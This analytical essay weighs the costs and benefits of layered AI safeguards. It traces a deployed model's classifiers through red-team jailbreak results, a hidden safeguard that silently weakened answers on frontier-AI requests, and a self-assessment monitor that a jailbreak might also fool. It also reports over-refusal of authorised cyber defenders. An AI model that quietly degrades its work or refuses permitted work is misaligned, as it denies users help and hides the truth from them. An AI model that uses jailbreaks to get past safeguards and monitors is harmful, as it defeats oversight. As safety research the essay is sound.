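Developers can easily overlook refusals. According to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, a request that exceeds the rate limit returns an error, but a request that a classifier refuses returns a successful response. Anthropic's system also marks refused requests as succeeded in batch jobs, where a developer submits many requests together. An app could therefore refuse hundreds of customers without its operators noticing, if their dashboard counts only errors.

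Users often learn even less, because the developer decides what to show them. Red Hat's employee got a one-sentence message that gave no reason. Fable 5's safeguard on AI research originally gave no notice. There is a case for some vagueness, since an attacker who knew which phrase had triggered a classifier could change it and try again. But a general category reveals much less than the exact phrase, and it lets an honest user judge whether rewording is worth the effort.

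Retrying a refused request has drawbacks that the user may not notice. Anthropic warns that resending it to the same model usually produces another refusal. Each attempt is a new request, so it presumably counts towards the rate limit, and according to Anthropic's 2025 guide, usage was reported for billing even when the classifier refused. The company's current guide to refusals explains how to retry but not whether repeated refusals affect an account's standing.

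At Microsoft and OpenAI, repeated flags count against a customer. Suppose a coding tool automatically retries each refused request three times on the same model, and each retry is flagged too. A developer whose harmless work triggers 20 false alarms in a day would generate 80 flagged requests. If the provider reviews accounts with more than 50, the retries would cause the developer's account to be reviewed.

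A provider could count a chain of retries as one event, but then an attacker's 80 different wordings of a request would also count as one. A reasonable compromise would be to count exact repeats once and reworded requests separately. Software that resends the same text would no longer inflate the count, and someone searching for a gap in the classifier would still leave a record.

How a user can appeal depends on what the system did. For a single block, approved members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme can report a mistake through a form, and Hugging Face complained to the providers directly. Such reports can improve the classifier later but rarely help with the task that was blocked. Customers usually have more time to object to action against an account, because the provider tends to contact them first.

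Anyone reviewing an appeal needs to know which layer blocked the request, which version was running and exactly what text it received. If the employee at Red Hat had appealed, a reviewer who looked only at the words "refresh laptop" would have reversed the block without fixing the fault that caused it, and the next person could have been blocked too.

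## What one deployed stack did to real users: Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 has an unusually full public record for a deployed safeguard stack. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and made four large changes to its safeguards over the next three months, usually with an explanation. Outside testers also recorded how often the safeguards interrupted them. The record covers false alarms much more fully than misses, because people complain when their questions are blocked, while successful attackers have reason to stay quiet.

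### The stack at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners. In the spring, the company had considered a model of this class too disruptive to release publicly with any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before Fable 5's launch.

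The new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic explained at launch that when a classifier fired in its own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Through the API, the system blocked the request unless the developer had set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A false alarm could therefore give an app user a weaker answer and leave an API user with none.

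The cybersecurity safeguards followed the probe-and-classifier design that Cunningham and colleagues had tested, so Fable 5 doesn't fit any one of the three views. Anthropic added safeguards, but also arranged them as a cascade and replaced many refusals with fallbacks.

Before launch, Anthropic used an automated attacker to try to get several models to complete short offensive security tasks, with up to 400 turns per task. The attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. These results support the case for stronger safeguards, but not specifically for adding another layer, because Opus 4.8 already had some cybersecurity safeguards and the models themselves differed.

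In another test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The limit was 300 turns, but an agent can do a fair amount in 27.

Outside testers found more weaknesses. Within a few hours, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive security. After roughly two more days, it could sometimes get through several steps of a malicious agent task but couldn't reliably complete a long one. In a public bounty programme, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each limited to one task. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and couldn't automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after a block.

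Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It relied on them to slow attackers until the company could detect a jailbreak and respond, so the monitoring layers mattered even if the classifiers performed as planned.

One outside firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get past the safeguards on a ransomware task and failed. It found that the classifiers detected the broader pattern of an operation as well as risky keywords. This is some evidence against Suiche's impression that keywords alone triggered the blocks, although a ransomware test can't show how the classifiers treated his ordinary work.

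The new classifiers made no detectable difference to harmful requests in general. On a test covering 16 policy areas, Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 96.94% of harmful prompts and Mythos 5, which lacks the classifiers, to 97.09%, a gap within the margin of error. The classifiers cover only a few of those areas, so this result doesn't mean they failed. Adding the standing instructions Anthropic uses on Claude.ai raised Fable 5's rate to 98.51%, which cut its harmful responses by about half. In the areas the classifiers don't cover, better written instructions did more to prevent harmful responses than the new classifiers did.

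### What "under 5% of sessions" leaves out

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't a false-alarm rate, because it includes correct flags. It is also an average over people who use the model for very different things. Suppose the sessions divide like this:

| Users | Share of all sessions | Their sessions with a fallback | Contribution to the average |
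|---|---|---|---|
| Life scientists | 2% | 90% | 1.8 points |
| Security professionals | 2% | 80% | 1.6 points |
| Everyone else | 96% | 1% | about 1 point |

The average is 4.4%, which is below 5%, but the model is almost useless to the life scientists. If they give up and leave, the average falls to 2.6% without any change to the safeguards. A provider that tracks only this average could mistake losing its most frustrated users for an improvement.

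Counting sessions also doesn't show how much of each session the safeguards disrupted, because a session counts once whether one message fell back or all of them did. And even if every user's sessions each had the same independent 5% chance of a fallback, a person who opened 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of at least one.

The numbers in the table are invented, but independent tests suggest that the real distribution was similarly uneven. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks. The biology result was predictable, because Anthropic had announced that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8.

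Some of the blocked questions were very basic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology set off the safeguards. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* presents his experience as a sign that the 5% figure didn't hold in practice, but an immunologist could trigger fallbacks all day while the overall average stayed below 5%.

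By the next day, the protein question got a normal answer. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent study that put harmless exam questions to Fable 5 and used Opus 4.8 as a control, warns of such changes. Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model, so any false-alarm rate describes only the period when it was measured.

### The safeguard that gave no notice

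Anthropic had also put a safeguard on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure or designing the chips to train large models. The original system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), described new interventions to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests. Fable 5 itself still answered, but less well, and users were not told. This description was on page 13 of the 319-page system card, and the launch announcement did not mention the safeguard, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out.

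Some reports put the share of traffic it affected at 0.03%, and others at 0.05%. The lower figure has better support. Fortune (2026) gave it as Anthropic's estimate the day after launch, before the company rewrote that part of the system card. Velosa, a blogger who draws on Fortune's reporting, gives the same figure. The revised card contains no estimate.

The difference is only between 300 and 500 requests per million, and it matters less than how concentrated the affected traffic was. Velosa adds that this traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of them. The organisations were probably much larger than average, but even if they sent 2% of all traffic, the safeguard would have affected 1.5% of their requests, 50 times the overall rate.

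Many researchers who tolerated the visible filters objected to the hidden safeguard. Nathan Lambert, whose earlier criticism concerned the same safeguard, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the cybersecurity and biology filters could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its power to impose them and consistent in doing so. He considered the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model, since they wouldn't know whether a poor answer reflected its ability or an intervention.

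Anthropic backed down late on June 10. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

Anthropic hid the safeguard because a hidden one can be narrower. If users see a notice every time a request is blocked, they can reword the request until the notice disappears and learn what triggers it. A company that expects this has to block more broadly, which also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it decided to make the safeguard visible, and told Fortune that users might see more false positives.

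The reason is plausible, but secrecy made it impossible to check. A developer who got bad advice about a training pipeline would probably blame the model or their own question, and wouldn't report a false alarm. Anthropic would lose the complaints that help it find mistakes in its other classifiers. Fallback is central to the case for arranging layers differently. It works much better when users know it has happened, because they can reword the question or go elsewhere.

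The change didn't satisfy everyone, since the restriction itself remained. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Anthropic also gave quite different reasons for the restriction. In the system card, it worried about speeding up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. A spokesperson quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also mentioned keeping America's advantage in chips and the company's ban on using Claude to build competing models. Jeremy Howard responded to the worry about speed by proposing the reverse rule, which would bar the leading lab from using its own best model for frontier AI work but let everyone else do so.

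### What fallbacks did to benchmark scores

Benchmark results depended heavily on how testers handled flagged questions. They could count the fallback model's answer, score the question as a failure, or leave it out. The resulting scores measure different things, so scores in different rows below shouldn't be compared. All the scores come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

| Test | Tasks affected | Opus 4.8's answers included | Alternative score |
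|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% | 64.9 (first place) | None given |
| Vals Index | Not given | 75.14% | 74.92%, refusals counted as failures |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | Not given | 93.18% (second place) | 55.56% (94th place), refusals counted as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | 22.0% | 22.8%, only tasks Fable 5 finished itself |

The two rows from Vals AI show the same problem as the session average. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall index, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 37.6 points. A scientist choosing a model from the overall index would not have seen that drop. For the score to fall that far, Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 37.6% of the questions correctly in Fable 5's place. If it got about 93% of its questions right, the safeguards flagged roughly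 40% of the test.

The GPQA result also shows how much performance a fallback model can preserve. With Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, the product still came second. Most of these false alarms made little difference to a user who only wanted an exam question answered.

Fallback may have reduced performance more on Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks for agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Differences in task difficulty could explain part of that gap. The published figures are also inconsistent. If the safeguards diverted 35% of tasks, the combined pass rate should be about 21.0%, not the published 22.0%. A diverted share of about 15% would produce the published rate, so the testers may have counted some affected tasks differently.

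The switch was easy to miss because Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work, and an ordinary developer comparing two models on a few tasks might not have thought to look.

Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread across many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because it didn't want to hand over its private questions. The retention rule blocked no requests, but it reduced what outsiders could learn about the model.

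### The suspension and the July classifier

On June 12, three days after launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of the Amazon report, in which researchers bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

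The classifiers did miss this in a narrow sense, but Anthropic argued that the miss did little to help an attacker. The company tested whether eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could. Anthropic said the technique had reached only the safety margin. The company was assessing its own product while trying to get the export controls lifted, but anyone with access to the same models and the report could check the comparison.

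The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report, and said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also admitted that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

Even a small increase in the false-alarm rate would matter because so many people use Claude for programming. If a service handles ten million coding requests a day, an increase of 0.1 percentage points diverts 10,000 more harmless ones. The July classifier stopped one known technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. The harm this directly prevented wouldn't be enough to justify the diverted requests. But the classifier was also part of how Anthropic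 resolved its dispute with the government, and without a resolution nobody would have had Fable 5.

The episode is less useful as a test of whether to add layers. Anthropic called the classifier "improved", which could mean it replaced an older one. The 99% figure also covers one technique that the company already knew about and had trained against, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a different one.

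There is little independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), a trade-press article, attributes both that judgement and the 99% figure to Anthropic.

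Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft considers how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, but a plain miss rate would count it the same as a jailbreak that let a novice attack a power grid.

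### The August rewrite

On August 7, Anthropic announced the largest published reduction in Fable 5's false alarms. It had rewritten the rules in the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

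The 85% overall reduction mainly helped people with everyday questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions. Fable 5 still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, so a virologist could have seen almost no change. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

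Users had noticed the earlier over-blocking. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a running joke and mentions reports of sessions that stopped partway through a task. These complaints support the published claim that over-blocking fell, but they can't confirm by how much. No outside tester appears to have measured the same traffic before and after the rewrite.

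The published evidence on misses is weaker still. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" fire on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no miss rate. The 85% figure can't fill the gap. Suppose that the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them on content that the rules restrict:

| | Before | After, with no catches lost | After, with a tenth of catches lost |
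|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| On restricted content | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| False alarms | 900 | 50 | 60 |

Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases, but in the last column, ten restricted requests that the old classifier caught now reach Fable 5. To tell the two outcomes apart, Anthropic would have to run both classifiers on the same restricted requests, ideally including new jailbreak attempts, and publish the results. It may have already run this comparison internally.

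In the announcement, Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser policy. It describes the classifier as better at distinguishing harmless from dual-use questions, and its diagram also shows a narrower safety margin. If accuracy produced most of the improvement, Anthropic gave up little protection. If the narrower margin did, some minor jailbreaks that used to reach only harmless material might now get closer to something dangerous.

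Anthropic got rid of most biology fallbacks by writing better rules for a single classifier, without adding, removing or reordering layers. That is awkward for all three views. Supporters of fewer layers were right that Fable 5 blocked far too much, but one classifier seems to have caused most of the trouble in biology because it was too broad.

In early July, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5. If Opus 5 gives better answers, false alarms became less disruptive as well as rarer, and the 85% figure understates the improvement for users.

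### Fable 5.1 and later changes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and said its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic now allowing the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. The company counts a block as a false positive when the request falls outside the classifier's intended scope, so blocking the same request to find a vulnerability could be correct in August and a false positive in September, even though its risk had not changed.

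This makes the July classifier look worse. Amazon's technique had mostly got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, and the government shut down access to the model after learning of it. Two months after training a classifier to block that behavior, Anthropic allowed finding vulnerabilities as a normal use, though the exploit code in Amazon's report would still be off limits. Better monitoring or a better classifier may have made the looser rule safe by September, but the sequence is also consistent with the July restriction having been broader than the risk required.

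Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the cybersecurity change in terms of interventions instead, reporting that some users could see roughly 60% fewer per session. Interventions include correct blocks, so this isn't the same as 60% fewer false positives. Axios also lists 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is probably the August figure again, since a second cut of that size would have left only about 2% of the original fallbacks.

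Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He has a commercial interest in customers using several models, but his comment is one of the few signs of what people did after repeated blocks. It is unknown how many switched or whether any of them were attackers.

Anthropic also relaxed the retention rule that had kept the ARC Prize Foundation away, letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

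Reuters reported the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Under the rule in June's system card, requests flagged in Anthropic's apps fall back to the most recent Opus model. If that rule still applies, users whose requests trigger a classifier now get answers from Opus 5.5, which could make false alarms less disruptive even if the classifiers haven't changed.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 16, 2026) describes the latest published change, a monitoring layer in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude returns a brief assessment that includes the type of harm, whether it refused, and a priority score for human review. This needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Anthropic has used the method since June,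 so it may have been running for much of the period when users were complaining about the classifiers.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That is about 10,000 false flags per million conversations, far too many for people to read without the priority scores. But a false flag here doesn't interrupt the user, so many more of them are acceptable than with a classifier that blocks.

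Zhang and colleagues also say that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. This is the most direct evidence from Fable 5 for adding a layer, because the new layer apparently caught harm that the existing stack had missed, but it is Anthropic's own account. The 78% and 94% figures also compare one AI system with another, so harmful conversations that both missed don't count as misses. Yang found that AI judges tend to miss the same harmful actions, and here the judge is the same model that answered the request. A jailbreak that makes Claude treat a harmful request as innocent might also make it report that nothing was wrong.

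## When one more layer reduces net harm

Each time Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards, it traded some convenience for protection, or the reverse. Any provider that adds a layer makes a similar trade. Providers can judge the trade more easily if they measure the harm from missed misuse and the harm from wrongly blocked requests in the same unit, even if some of the numbers are guesses.

### The test

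Suppose a new layer stops *N* harmful requests a day that the existing layers would have let through. Each has an expected harm of *H*, the damage it could do multiplied by the chance that it does. If a share *d* of the people behind these requests get the same help elsewhere and cause the harm anyway, the layer prevents *N* × *H* × (1 − *d*) of expected harm a day.

The layer also adds *F* false refusals a day, at an average cost of *c*. It takes up reviewers' time, which costs *R*, and its alerts may distract them from harm they would otherwise have stopped, which costs *A*. The layer reduces net harm if:

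*N* × *H* × (1 − *d*) > *F* × *c* + *R* + *A*

*N* and *F* include only what the layer changes. If the main model would have refused a request anyway, a classifier that also blocks it adds nothing to either number.

Displacement can also be partial. If a blocked user switches to a weaker model that halves their chance of success, the block still prevents half of the expected harm.

### A layer that costs $5,000 a day

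Suppose a classifier adds 5,000 false refusals a day, and each does about a dollar of harm, perhaps by making a user spend a minute or two rewording a question. The classifier also stops one harmful request a day that the other layers would have missed. Ignoring the cost of reviewers, it reduces net harm if that request's expected harm is more than $5,000.

If half of the people the classifier stops get the same help elsewhere, the threshold doubles to $10,000. If the classifier also tends to miss the same requests as the existing layers, it might add only one catch every ten days. The false refusals over those ten days cost $50,000, and the one catch has only a 50% chance of keeping the person from getting help, so the threshold rises to $100,000.

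Having people review appeals raises the threshold further. If 1% of the wrongly refused users appeal, and each appeal takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, appeals cost $500 a day. If the extra work also tires reviewers enough that they miss one more harmful request every 20 days, those misses cancel half of the classifier's catches.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Expected harm per request at which the layer breaks even |
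|---|---|
| One extra catch a day | $5,000 |
| Half of the people stopped get the same help elsewhere | $10,000 |
| One extra catch every ten days | $100,000 |
| Appeals cost $500 a day | $110,000 |
| Reviewers miss one more harmful request every 20 days | $220,000 |

Unlike the classifier's other drawbacks, reviewers' lost attention does more harm when each missed request is more harmful. If lost attention made reviewers miss one more harmful request every ten days, the classifier would cause as many misses as it prevented, and no value of *H* could justify adding it.

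False refusals that average a dollar each can also have very unequal costs. If 4,950 of them cost 10 cents each and the other 50 cost $90 each, the average is still about a dollar, but 1% of the refusals account for 90% of the cost. Verifying the professionals who made those 50 requests would help far more than saving everyone else a few seconds.

Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing reduces the loss from each wrongly flagged request. If harmless users lost 10 cents of value by getting a slightly worse answer, the $100,000 threshold would fall to $10,000. But harmful requests also go to the weaker model, so the provider has to subtract whatever useful help that model gives in response from the layer's benefit.

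### How a small chance of catastrophe can decide the result

If a request could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion, a one-in-ten-million chance of that outcome is enough to reach the $100,000 threshold.

A very rare disaster can also account for most of the average harm. Suppose a layer stops a million requests, one of which would have caused the $1 trillion disaster and the rest $100 of damage each. The average harm prevented per request is about $1,000,100, of which $1,000,000 comes from the disaster.

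Nobody can measure such a small chance by watching the layer at work. If a provider's layer made one catch every ten days, and each catch had a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing the disaster, the provider would wait about 270,000 years, on average, to prevent one. Both sides of the dispute therefore have to rely on forecasts.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the lower quartile was 0.005% and the upper quartile was 1%, a 200-fold difference.

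The classifier in the example costs $5,000 a day in false refusals, or about $1.8 million a year. If a major outbreak costs $1 trillion, the classifier would have to remove the following share of the total risk to pay for itself:

| Forecast | Chance of an outbreak in 2028 | Expected damage | Share of the risk the layer must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.005% | $50 million | 3.7% |
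| Median | 0.3% | $3 billion | 0.06% |
| Upper quartile | 1% | $10 billion | 0.02% |

Someone at the lower quartile would reasonably doubt that one more classifier could remove 3.7% of a risk that includes laboratory accidents. Someone at the median needs it to remove only about 0.06%, which is much easier to believe. The two could agree about every false alarm and every catch and still disagree about whether to add the layer.

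New evidence shifts these forecasts only slightly. The survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could explain. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the group with language models to succeed.

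After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, so trials like this may narrow the dispute. But the trial used mid-2025 models, so anyone who thinks newer models give much better help has a reason to discount it.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts directly about safeguards in an earlier survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase.

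This seems to strongly support safeguards, but it doesn't measure the value of one more classifier. The experts were judging a package that combined protection against jailbreaks with a rule keeping the strongest models closed and a legal requirement that DNA suppliers screen orders. That package would remove much of the displacement that weakens a single provider's block.

### Refusing people who prevent harm

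The example treats a false refusal as a nuisance, but refusing someone who is defending a network during an attack could let the attack continue. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data, studied this kind of refusal in March 2026.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request came from an authorised defender. The students used three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

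The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% of those for malware analysis, and none of those for reading logs.

Requests containing attack-like words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data. But the two rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained such words, and that these requests accounted for about 13% of refusals.

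The researchers' prediction test also suggests that the words themselves weren't the main cause of refusals. A classifier using a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time. Using only attack-like words and claims of authorisation, it did so 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. The researchers didn't compare matched pairs that differed only in vocabulary, so requests with attack-like words may also have asked for riskier help.

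Claims of authorisation didn't help. Students who mentioned the competition or said they were on the defending team were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. When the researchers rewrote those requests without the claims, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a model can't check such claims and attackers make them too. The result favours verifying accounts separately over asking users to explain themselves in the prompt.

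The study doesn't show which layer refused. The researchers searched the responses for phrases such as "I can't help", which could come from the model or from a filter's standard message. Trained refusal is probably the main source, since the search would have missed any filter that returned only an error code. The 12.2% also includes deflections and answers too vague to use, although Campbell's summary calls them all outright refusals.

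In a check of 200 responses, the search counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%, so Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds. But that sample can't be typical of the whole dataset, where the search counted only 12.2% as refusals. The reported agreement between the search and the readers implies that about 35 of the 100 responses the search counted as refusals were not refusals, and that five of the other 100 were. If those proportions hold across the whole dataset, the two errors nearly cancel and the true rate is still about 12%.

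These rates are for models that are now two years old. The paper also doesn't report whether teams that were refused more often scored worse, so *c* remains unknown for defenders and could be large.

A layer that stops one attacker and refuses 100 defenders breaks even if each defender's task would have prevented 1% of the harm the attacker would have caused. If half of the blocked attackers go elsewhere and cause the same harm, refusing the defenders does twice as much harm as the layer prevents. Higher stakes change neither result, because they raise the value of the defenders' work by the same proportion. The risk of catastrophe is therefore a weaker reason to add a layer when the layer would also refuse people who might help prevent the catastrophe, such as vaccine researchers.

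Some commentators think defenders gain more from access than attackers do. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that as many defenders as possible should have advanced AI tools, even if some malicious users get them too, because adversaries will eventually obtain similar tools. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both arguments are plausible, and which one holds may depend on whether the defender is a software company that can install a patch overnight or a hospital with ten-year-old machines.

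### Whether the same help is available elsewhere

Displacement depends first on what other models can do. Open-weights models matter most because users can run them privately and remove their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that retraining on harmful examples can disable a model's built-in protections.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its general index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

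The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures cybersecurity separately and puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In longer simulated attacks on networks, it matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. Safeguards hardly impeded the tests of the open models. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

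By October, GLM-5.3 had become the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits, at about $1,000 each, for six Firefox releases before users had received the fixes.

An average gap in months is a poor guide to the hardest tasks, which may matter most. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested a newer open model, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench, the test based on browser flaws. According to The Decoder, it helped with offensive cyber tasks without refusing, but it was far behind the leading American models and couldn't complete the hardest levels. An attacker who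 needs help at that level may have no alternative to the leading American models.

A block on a frontier model therefore delays harm until open models catch up. Suppose that takes six months for a blocked task, and the share of blocked users who can get the same help elsewhere rises steadily from zero to 100%. In the example with one catch a day, the layer breaks even at $5,000 per request on release day, $10,000 after three months and $30,000 after five. After six months, the layer no longer prevents any harm, but it still causes 5,000 false refusals a day.

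The delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time. That benefit shrinks if the same layer also slows the repairs.

### Whether blocked users switch

Somebody refused by one model might give up even if they could use another. No published study appears to have tracked what people do after an AI safeguard refuses them. Hugging Face and the engineer techtipsy both switched to open models when safeguards stopped their security work, but both had legitimate work to finish and the skill to use an alternative.

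The closest evidence comes from the closure of MrDeepfakes, a major site for sexual deepfakes, which are synthetic explicit images of real people made without their consent. The site shut down in May 2025, about a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied sexual deepfakes in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*.

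The researchers measured deepfake activity on three other sites. They used posts in each site's other pornographic categories to estimate how many deepfake posts it would have had without the two events. On all three sites, deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimate, with more posts and requests and, in some cases, more new contributors.

This suggests that many users moved, though not necessarily all. The study didn't follow individual MrDeepfakes users, and activity on one of the three sites began to rise before the bill passed. Joining another forum may be easier than learning to run an open model, so chatbot users could be less likely to switch.

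In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that making misuse harder reduces harm even when it can't prevent misuse. In the adult Reddit communities they examined, two model families accounted for about 86% of the search results for open video models used for sexual content. They argue that a few capable, weakly protected models drive most of the abuse.

Supporters and critics of safeguards could both cite this pattern. Users evidently prefer models that are easy to misuse, which suggests that some would give up if every model were hard to misuse. But adding a safeguard to one model may just send them to another that is still easy to misuse. The counts cover sexual content in general, which the researchers used as a proxy for abuse.

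### Looking for a fall in real misuse

Laboratory tests measure whether a layer stops attacks, but a fall in actual misuse would be better evidence that it reduces harm. One of the few public measurements of misuse concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok's account to alter photographs of real people, often women, to show them in revealing clothing.

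AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of 20,000 sampled images generated by that account showed people in minimal attire. By January 13–14, the share had fallen below 10%. These figures don't measure consent, but they come from real use and the drop is large.

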